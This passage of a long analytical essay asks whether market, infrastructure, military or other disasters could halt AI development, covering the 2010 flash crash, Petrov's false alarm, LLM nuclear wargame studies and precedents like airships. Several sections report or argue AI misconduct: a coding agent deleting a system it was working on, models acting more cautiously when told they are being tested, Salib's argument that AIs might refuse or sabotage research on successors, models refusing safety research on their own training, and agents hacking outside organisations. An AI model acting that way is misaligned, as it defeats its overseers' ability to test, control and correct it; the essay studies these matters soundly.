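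Persuasion tools might do the most harm by worsening another disaster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people refused masks and vaccines because they did not trust health authorities. In a worse pandemic, tools that deepened this distrust could keep infections rising after doctors had a vaccine that would otherwise have made them fall.

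## Could automated weapons, markets and infrastructure do it?

Automated weapons could halt AI development by helping to start a nuclear war, while failures in markets or infrastructure would probably only delay it. In all three areas, people already let software make important decisions, so it could do harm without breaking into anything or persuading anyone.

### How working systems can fail together

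Automated systems can fail together even when each one does its job, because they react to one another. The two booksellers whose programs raised a book's price to more than $23 million are a simple example. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first one's, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered one. Both rules make sense alone, but together they multiplied the price in every round by

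0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268.

If this product is above 1, the price keeps growing. A $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The owners would have more than seven weeks to notice at one round a day, but less than a minute at one round a second.

Systems can also fail together because they share a fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and staff had to repair them by hand. If thousands of organisations relied on the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once, and a backup system that used the same model would not help.

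People may also be slow to switch off a system they depend on. Power grid operators, for example, might hesitate to stop the grid's control software because doing so could itself cause a blackout.

### The flash crash of 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). A program handled the sale, with a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

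Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon held more contracts than they wanted and began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

All this trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next, even if the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly.

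By 2:45:28 pm the price of the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, according to official findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*. The exchange's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment but share prices kept falling.

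Many firms' trading programs had shut down because prices were moving strangely, and the shutdowns left some shares with almost no buyers. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for one cent. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and roughly $1 trillion in share value had temporarily disappeared. Traders checked their systems and returned, and most prices had recovered by 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

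Chilton, a commissioner at a US market regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed fake orders to mislead other traders. But his orders could have this effect only because other people's programs reacted to them as designed.

The five-second pause worked because its designers had decided in advance when trading should stop, so nobody had to understand the problem first. It also helped that traders could wait five seconds without harm and that the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards.

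### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The SEC, the main US stock market regulator, explains how in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 staff moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the unused function, which would no longer stop when an order had been filled.

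In July 2012 a technician installed new software but missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the missed server the switch still turned on that function.

From about 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as warnings. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades.

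Staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the trading software. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to use the old function too, which made things worse.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute of the failure. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to AP. Investors rescued the company, and it merged with a rival the following year.

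Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any time, but they had no instructions about when to do so and tried to repair it while it was still trading. The harm grew faster than they could work out its cause. Even so, most of the loss fell on Knight. The failure moved the prices of dozens of shares, but the rest of the market kept working.

### The 1983 false alarm

A missile strike, unlike a stock trade, can't be cancelled afterwards. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet relations with the United States were very bad.

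The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new and imperfect, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so he may not have prevented a war alone. But the incident shows that a useful human check requires knowledge from outside the warning system and enough time to use it, and Petrov had both. An officer who saw only an AI system's conclusion that an attack was almost certain would have had much less reason to disagree.

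Even a reliable human check can fail if it is needed often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system raises one serious false alarm a year and the officer on duty recognises it 99% of the time. The chance that at least one false alarm gets past the officers in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. National leaders might still recognise the mistake, but they would have even less time than the officers.

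AI could make this harder by leaving less time for decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a war could escalate without any AI system deciding to start one. Suppose one country's software detects unusual troop movements and recommends a higher state of alert. The rival's software treats the alert as preparation for an attack and recommends a slightly stronger response. As with the booksellers' prices, each step could follow a sensible rule while the responses kept growing, and no institution can pause both armies the way an exchange can pause trading for five seconds.

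Some governments might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. The paper suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It accepts that AI might make some decisions more rational, but warns that a system short of superintelligence could overlook things people understand intuitively.

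### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make or recommend decisions about war. The most recent experiment, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7.

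Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing to start the war. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but after the sentence was added, civilian casualties were the most important factor for 12.

The scenarios were very simple, so neither average is a good guide to what a model would do in a real crisis. But the difference between the two averages is a problem for anyone who tests military AI, because a model might seem cautious in an announced safety test and act less cautiously in use.

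*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight slightly older models. In crisis scenarios involving a nuclear-armed state, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended use less than 2% of the time.

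The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who consulted such a model twice might get very different advice. But the researchers did not put the questions to human experts, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent. The multiple-choice answers also left out options real leaders have, such as asking for more information or consulting allies.

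Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of a crisis and had them choose the final move. They report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran longer crisis simulations, in which three models played rival leaders in 21 games. Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game that had one.

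All-out nuclear war was rare in Payne's simulation. A model deliberately chose it once. It happened two more times because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstanding. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an action so extreme that one such replacement caused all-out war.

These games also have serious limits. There were only 21, and the ones with deadlines used different scenarios from the ones without, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the games offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". It predicts that AI will matter more by changing how people think about nuclear strategy than by making launch decisions.

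Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models in an earlier wargame also escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Together, the experiments give good reason not to let these models make nuclear decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a war is, since that depends mainly on what power governments give the models.

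### Promises of human control

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders of the United States and China had agreed in talks that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports China's broader account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

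These statements are useful, but a person can make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the analysis and the list of options. If all of these are wrong in the same way, the person may approve a disastrous action without realising it. A stronger agreement would also ensure that the person has time and independent information, as Petrov did.

### The cloud outage of December 2025

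Infrastructure operators have begun to use AI agents too. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account. It blamed the engineers' access settings, which gave broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with manual changes. It also said the outage affected only the service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon later required a second person to review this kind of access.

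The two accounts agree more than they seem to. Bad settings can explain why the agent was able to delete the system, but not why it did. Either way, the consequences were minor, and the incident is weak evidence that coding agents could bring down a large part of the internet.

A much larger Amazon outage, in October 2025, did not involve an AI agent. Two copies of a program were updating the records that tell other software where to find a database. One copy was delayed and replaced a new record with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old record during routine cleanup, leaving none. The automatic repair system couldn't fix this, so engineers fixed it by hand. Some problems lasted about 15 hours and affected thousands of websites and apps.

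Power grids can fail in a similar way. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and operators did not realise how serious their problems were. As power lines failed, electricity moved to other lines and overloaded them. Automatic devices disconnected those lines to protect them, which pushed more electricity onto the rest. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, though most had it back within two days.

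### Will ordinary engineering be enough?

Richard Ngo has considered the risk that a single fault might cause a global catastrophe if the world came to depend on a few central services run by AI. He thinks people will probably prevent this in the usual ways, because the danger is easy to foresee and many people already distrust AI and doubt its reliability.

A reader replied that the flash crash was evidence against such confidence, at least for financial markets. Market regulators had strong reasons to prevent a crash but did not foresee how the trading programs would interact.

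Later events give some support to both of them. After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce automatic pauses for individual shares. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) records that existing rules stopped the whole US stock market four times in March 2020, when the pandemic caused panic selling. Trading resumed each time. But on one day in August 2015, the new safeguards paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to value some investments.

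Knight Capital is stronger evidence for the reader's view. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule that required firms like Knight to control the risks of automated trading. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it met the rule. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on test data by mistake. Knight fixed only that problem, did not look for similar ones elsewhere, and had a much larger failure ten months later.

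Distrust of AI may also fade after years without an accident, even if a system still has a rare but serious fault. Engineers ordinarily improve systems by learning from failures, so Ngo's answer is convincing only where people can survive the first major failure.

### Which failure could grow large enough?

A market failure would be the easiest to contain. Exchanges can close, regulators can cancel trades and governments can rescue banks. A long financial crisis could delay AGI by years if it ruined the investors who pay for new data centres, but the chips, models and researchers' knowledge would survive.

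An infrastructure failure could do more damage, especially if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace. To halt AI development, it would have to do this at about the same time in most of the countries that build AI. That is unlikely by accident while countries run separate grids with different equipment. But if they all came to rely on the same few AI models, one fault could more easily affect several of them.

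Nuclear war is the most plausible way for one of these failures to halt AI development. The weapons already exist, so an AI system would not need to build anything or get past any defences. A false warning or bad advice from the system at the wrong moment could be enough. Even if people gave the order to launch, this would count as a loss of control if the operators could not correct the system's mistake before their leaders acted on it. A conventional war could interrupt the supply of chips, but it would also give governments a reason to spend more on military AI.

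## What would physically stop AI development, and for how long?

Destroying any one thing that AI development depends on would probably only delay it. Stopping it would require damaging several of these things at once, along with the industries and skills needed to replace them.

### What frontier AI needs

Developing the most advanced AI takes chips, the machines that make them, electricity, data centres, networks, skilled people and a lot of money. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take to replace most of each if the rest of the economy still worked.

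| Input | Where most of it is | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factories in Taiwan, with smaller shares in South Korea and the United States | Three to five years for a new factory |
| Chip-making machines | One Dutch company makes the most advanced kind | Several years, or perhaps more than a decade if the company is lost too |
| Electricity | Spread across many separate grids | About two years for wind or solar plants, four for gas or coal, ten for nuclear |
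| Data centres | Many sites, mainly in the United States and China | Months to a few years, given chips and power |
| Networks | Many cables and routes | Days to weeks for a cut cable |
| Skilled people | A few cities, including San Francisco, London and Beijing | Years, or a generation if universities close |
| Capital | A few very large companies and their investors | Years after a severe financial crisis |

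The weakest points in AI development are the chips and the machines that make them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each one cost about $200 million, contained hundreds of thousands of components and travelled in 40 freight containers, according to Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By late 2022 ASML had made only about 150 and was shipping roughly 50 a year. If a war had destroyed all 150 but spared ASML, replacing them would have taken about three years.

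Losing ASML and its main suppliers would be much worse. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until 2019. A second attempt would probably go faster, because engineers would know that the method works and might still have the designs.

In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has since opened an advanced factory in Arizona, which took almost four years to build and bring into production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company's factories in Taiwan would stop working if an invader seized them, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software.

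But AI developers could fall back on older technology. Nvidia's A100, which companies used to train many of the leading models of the early 2020s, did not need EUV machines. Older lithography machines are far more common, and several companies make them. If every EUV machine disappeared, AI would become slower and more expensive, but developers could still train powerful models.

The chips already in data centres would also keep working. Suppose each chip lasts five years and production stops. If companies had been installing the same number of chips every year, 40% of the chips in use when production stopped would still work three years later. If companies had been doubling the number every year, 77% would still work, because most of the chips would be fairly new. AI companies could spend those years improving their software while somebody rebuilt the factories.

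A loss of funding would slow AI development without destroying anything. After the Great Depression began, US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. But people still invented a great deal in the 1930s, and a government that saw AI as vital to its security could pay for it when private investors would not.

### When a delay becomes a halt

The times in the table can add up. A chip factory can't run without a reliable power grid, and it can't make advanced chips without lithography machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairing the grid takes four years, rebuilding the lithography industry takes ten and building chip factories takes four. Chip production would resume after ten years if people could do all three jobs at once, but after 18 if each job had to wait for the one before it.

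Even 18 years is only on the border between a delay and a halt. To stop AI for much longer, a disaster would also have to remove what is needed for repairs, such as specialist engineers, international trade and governments able to organise the work. A worldwide nuclear war could do this, and a very deadly pandemic might too. Engineers learn much of how to run a chip factory from experience, so if too many of them died, the survivors might have the right equipment but be unable to make it work.

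### A forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probabilities of several of these interruptions. They did so to calculate the chance that people would develop "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got 0.4%.

Five of the steps each require avoiding a derailment, an event that would prevent transformative AGI from arriving by the deadline. The paper also gives estimates for 2100, which were made to test the method. The bottom row of the table shows the product of the five figures in each column.

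| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

The estimate for war combines two probabilities. The first is an estimated 40% chance of a severe war by the end of 2042, with most of the risk coming from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The second is an estimated 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Multiplying them gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI, and therefore a 70% chance that it doesn't.

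Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use "AI-caused delay" for delay caused by early AGIs that act to slow further progress or advise people to slow it, not for a disaster caused by AI tools. They therefore give no separate figure for such a disaster, but part of that risk falls under other headings. For example, they give engineered pandemics a 5% chance of derailing AGI by 2043 and expect progress in AI to make such pandemics more likely.

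The two columns also suggest that they expected most derailments only to delay AGI. On their figures, war, pandemic and depression together have about a 40% chance of pushing AGI past 2043, but only a 16% chance of keeping it from being built by 2100, even though the later deadline leaves 57 more years for something to go wrong. They reasoned that developers could lose decades and still finish by 2100, so only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting lack of interest, would stop them.

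### Should anyone multiply these numbers?

Critics objected that a war or a depression would make AGI harder to build, but not impossible. On this view, a forecaster should estimate how many years each event would delay AGI and add up the delays. Good luck elsewhere could then offset a setback, whereas multiplying probabilities assumes that every step must succeed.

Another objection was that disasters cause one another. The First World War, for example, contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated each probability assuming the other derailments had not happened, which is the correct way to multiply the probabilities of linked events. They also thought that the worst wars, pandemics and depressions of the past century looked fairly independent.

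Their method is sound if they estimated the probabilities that way, but this is hard to do by intuition. If the derailments all tended to happen together, the chance of avoiding every one could be as high as 70% instead of 38%, because 70% is the lowest figure in the 2043 column.

A halt requires several things to fail at once, so links between disasters matter even more for a halt than for a delay. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one but only a 1% chance of both. If they always happen together, both of those chances are 10%. Links between disasters therefore make it more likely that several things will fail at once, but also that people will escape harm altogether.

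Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains how one kind of harm from AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with the next. Frequent cyberattacks could exhaust the institutions that would have to respond to a pandemic, and disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what to do. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study.

AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, which probably leaves less time for a disaster to happen before AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. If the risk of a severe war is the same every year, their 40% chance of one over 20 years becomes about 12% over five.

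The annual risk may rise over time, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already raised their estimate for war because they expected rival powers to feel threatened as AGI came closer. More capable tools could also make each remaining year more dangerous.

### Could AI systems block their successors?

AI systems might stop AI development without destroying anything, by refusing to build more capable systems or by sabotaging people who try. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually assume instead that such an AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

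He imagines an AI trained to make paperclips. Because bending metal earned it rewards in training, it has learned to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor, which discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would have done better not to build it, because it now wastes metal on what the first AI sees as the wrong activity and is too powerful to stop.

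Salib argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a more powerful AI, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects recognising the risk to come first because it is the easiest. Most people can understand that risk, but only a few can improve the most advanced systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at about human level, at least if the AIs get what they want.

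The AIs might also try to stop people from developing AI further. Salib suggests that they could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends. They would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

This argument gives little reason to expect a halt before AGI. The pause Salib describes would come when AI is roughly at human level, so by most definitions AGI would already exist. He also excludes tools that have no model of their own goals. Such a tool would have no reason to resist a successor, so people could still use it to improve AI.

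Some current models refuse certain AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simulated research tasks inside an AI company. Two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with safety research, including work that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not show the same pattern, and the researchers found no sabotage by any model.

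These refusals are weak evidence for Salib's prediction. The models sometimes explained that people should oversee such work, which is different from fearing a successor. They also refused about as often when the research was on another model as when it was on themselves.

The forum essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs that help build more capable systems would speed up their own replacement. One reader described a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not think they could control the result. But people played the AIs, so the exercise shows only that the reasoning makes sense to people.

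Other readers doubted that a refusal would last. An AI might reason, as companies do, that if it held back, a rival would go ahead anyway. Developers could try to train the refusals out of their models. And if 99 out of 100 AI systems refused, the last one could still do the work. Salib's partial answer is that AIs might cooperate better than people can, for instance by letting one another inspect their code. He adds that only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves.

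*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people could also avoid the danger by moving in small steps, starting with a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. Salib doubts that an AI could reliably predict a change in its goals. After the change, the new version would want to keep its new goals.

If AIs did refuse, they would most likely delay AI development only until somebody solved alignment or trained a more compliant model. To halt it, they would have to hold back human researchers everywhere for decades, which would probably require AGI.

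### Would a halt last?

A collapse of civilisation is the clearest way to stop AI development for centuries, but people might eventually recover. Bales notes that the philosopher Toby Ord would count a collapse as an existential catastrophe if people never recovered.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how people might rebuild after a global catastrophe, estimated how long survivors who had gone back to hunting and gathering would need to regain today's level of technology. Her best-case estimate was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate was 1,000 to 33,000 years. Both are far shorter than the 200,000 to 300,000 years our species took the first time.

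Survivors would have several advantages over the first farmers. They could take metal from ruins and copy the machines they found there. They would also have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and roughly 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Rodriguez thinks survivors would have enough fuel too, although people have already used much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about twice as much coal as all of Britain did in 1850.

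She put the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, but this figure is less reassuring than it seems. She assumed that the main danger was extinction from natural causes before people had finished rebuilding, which she put at 1 in 870,000 per year. The chance of surviving for 100 years is then

(1 − 1/870,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.99%.

This calculation assumes that people will recover if they survive long enough. It leaves out the possibility that they survive but never industrialise again, or that they rebuild and then collapse a second time.

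Long stagnation is possible because industrialisation may have depended on luck. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. Rodriguez guessed that if history ran again, the right conditions would take about 10,000 years to appear after the start of farming, with a plausible range of 500 to 30,000 years.

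People can also lose a skill while they can still see its results. Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete buildings after the fall of Rome, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Books would help survivors avoid this, but some practical skills are hard to learn by reading.

Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020 and later published it with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised her, also thinks civilisation would probably recover. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues for leaving easily reached coal in the ground, partly because survivors might need it. He also warns that progress could stagnate without a collapse if populations shrink while new ideas become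 harder to find.

These disagreements are about whether a halt would be permanent. Even in Rodriguez's best case, AI development would stop for a century.

A less complete collapse could end much sooner. West Germany and Japan rebuilt their industries within about a decade of the Second World War, but they still had many skilled workers and received help from the United States. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no unharmed country to help. Survivors would also need a large economy before they could make advanced chips again. A single modern chip factory costs more than $10 billion and depends on thousands of suppliers, so a country of a few million people could not support the whole industry even if it had all the instructions.

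Survivors would have copies of open-weight models, which nobody had after earlier disasters. A small model can run on a laptop powered by a solar panel. It could help them repair a generator or make fertiliser, though it would sometimes be wrong. If some data centres also survived, developers could resume from existing models instead of starting again.

But these copies would not last without maintenance. Some storage drives lose their data after a few years without power, and most hard disks fail within decades. Survivors would have to keep copying the files onto working machines until they could build new ones. After a collapse lasting centuries, probably only the books would remain.

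## Do accidents lead people to halt a technology?

Accidents usually delay a technology rather than halt it, unless people have something better to use instead. A disaster could stop AI development, even with every chip factory still working, by frightening governments into forbidding it. No AI accident has been nearly that frightening, so most of the evidence comes from other technologies.

### Four precedents

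| Technology | What frightened people | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, March 1979; explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, April 1986 | None known at Three Mile Island; about 30 within months at Chernobyl, and an estimated 4,000 or more eventually | Halt in a few countries, slower growth worldwide |
| Passenger airships | *Hindenburg* fire, New Jersey, May 1937 | 36 | Halt |
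| Gene therapy | Jesse Gelsinger's death in a trial, September 1999 | 1 | Delay of years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' public warning, July 1974 | None | Delay of seven months for most experiments, longer for some |

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for ending the construction of nuclear plants there. Power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, reactors cost far more than planned, and the companies could burn coal instead. The accident then led to new safety rules that raised costs further. Regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, but companies finished dozens that they had already started, and American nuclear output roughly tripled between 1979 and 2000.

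Chernobyl was far worse, and countries' responses depended partly on what other energy sources they had. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors, relying instead on fossil fuels and imported electricity. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own and kept building reactors. Even at Chernobyl, the three surviving reactors went back into service, and Ukraine kept the last one running until December 2000 because it needed the power. The world now gets roughly three-quarters more electricity from nuclear plants than in 1986.

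Passenger airships are the only one of the four technologies that people gave up almost everywhere. Britain abandoned them after a crash in 1930 killed 48 people, more than died in the *Hindenburg* fire in 1937. That left a single German company running the only long-distance passenger service by the time of the fire. The company planned to use helium, which does not burn, in its next airship, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and refused to sell any. Aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships even without the fire. In June 1939 Pan American began to carry passengers from New York to Lisbon by flying boat in about 24 hours. The *Hindenburg* had taken two to three days to cross the Atlantic, for a similar fare.

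In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with drugs and diet, with a virus carrying a working copy of his faulty gene. He died four days later. The US drug regulator suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and many investors lost interest. Several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia. But many patients with inherited diseases had no other treatment, so researchers kept working and switched to safer viruses. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and US regulators approved their first for an inherited disease in 2017. Some of the 18 years between Gelsinger's death and the US approval would have passed anyway, because the early methods did not work well.

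In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The work had not hurt anyone, but the group worried that these experiments might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume with precautions. The moratorium held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no company was making money from it yet. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

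AI in 2026 has few of the features that made it easy to give up airships or to pause DNA experiments. It has no obvious substitute, several companies and two rival powers are competing to build it, and investors have spent enormous sums. Nuclear power and gene therapy are closer comparisons, and both survived. Four cases can't establish a rule, though. People also remember these cases because a backlash followed, so accidents probably interrupt technologies less often than the cases suggest.

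### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies paused some work after their agents hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, but only for weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the newest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. One reason for the pauses was the break-in at Hugging Face. Another was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

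Some of the changes will last longer than the pause. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to stop the activity. In June, they had let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which makes development more expensive but doesn't stop it.

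Anthropic suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, before any of the incidents became public. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

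The incidents had a greater effect on what people in the industry asked for. By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but a company that slows alone may lose to its rivals. The article also estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the industry.

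Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than separate decisions after each incident.

Anthropic's chief executive was among those who changed their minds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed how badly a group of agents could behave. The incident did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars. A near miss can influence powerful people before a disaster happens, but Amodei still does not support a halt and says that companies should keep training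 models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

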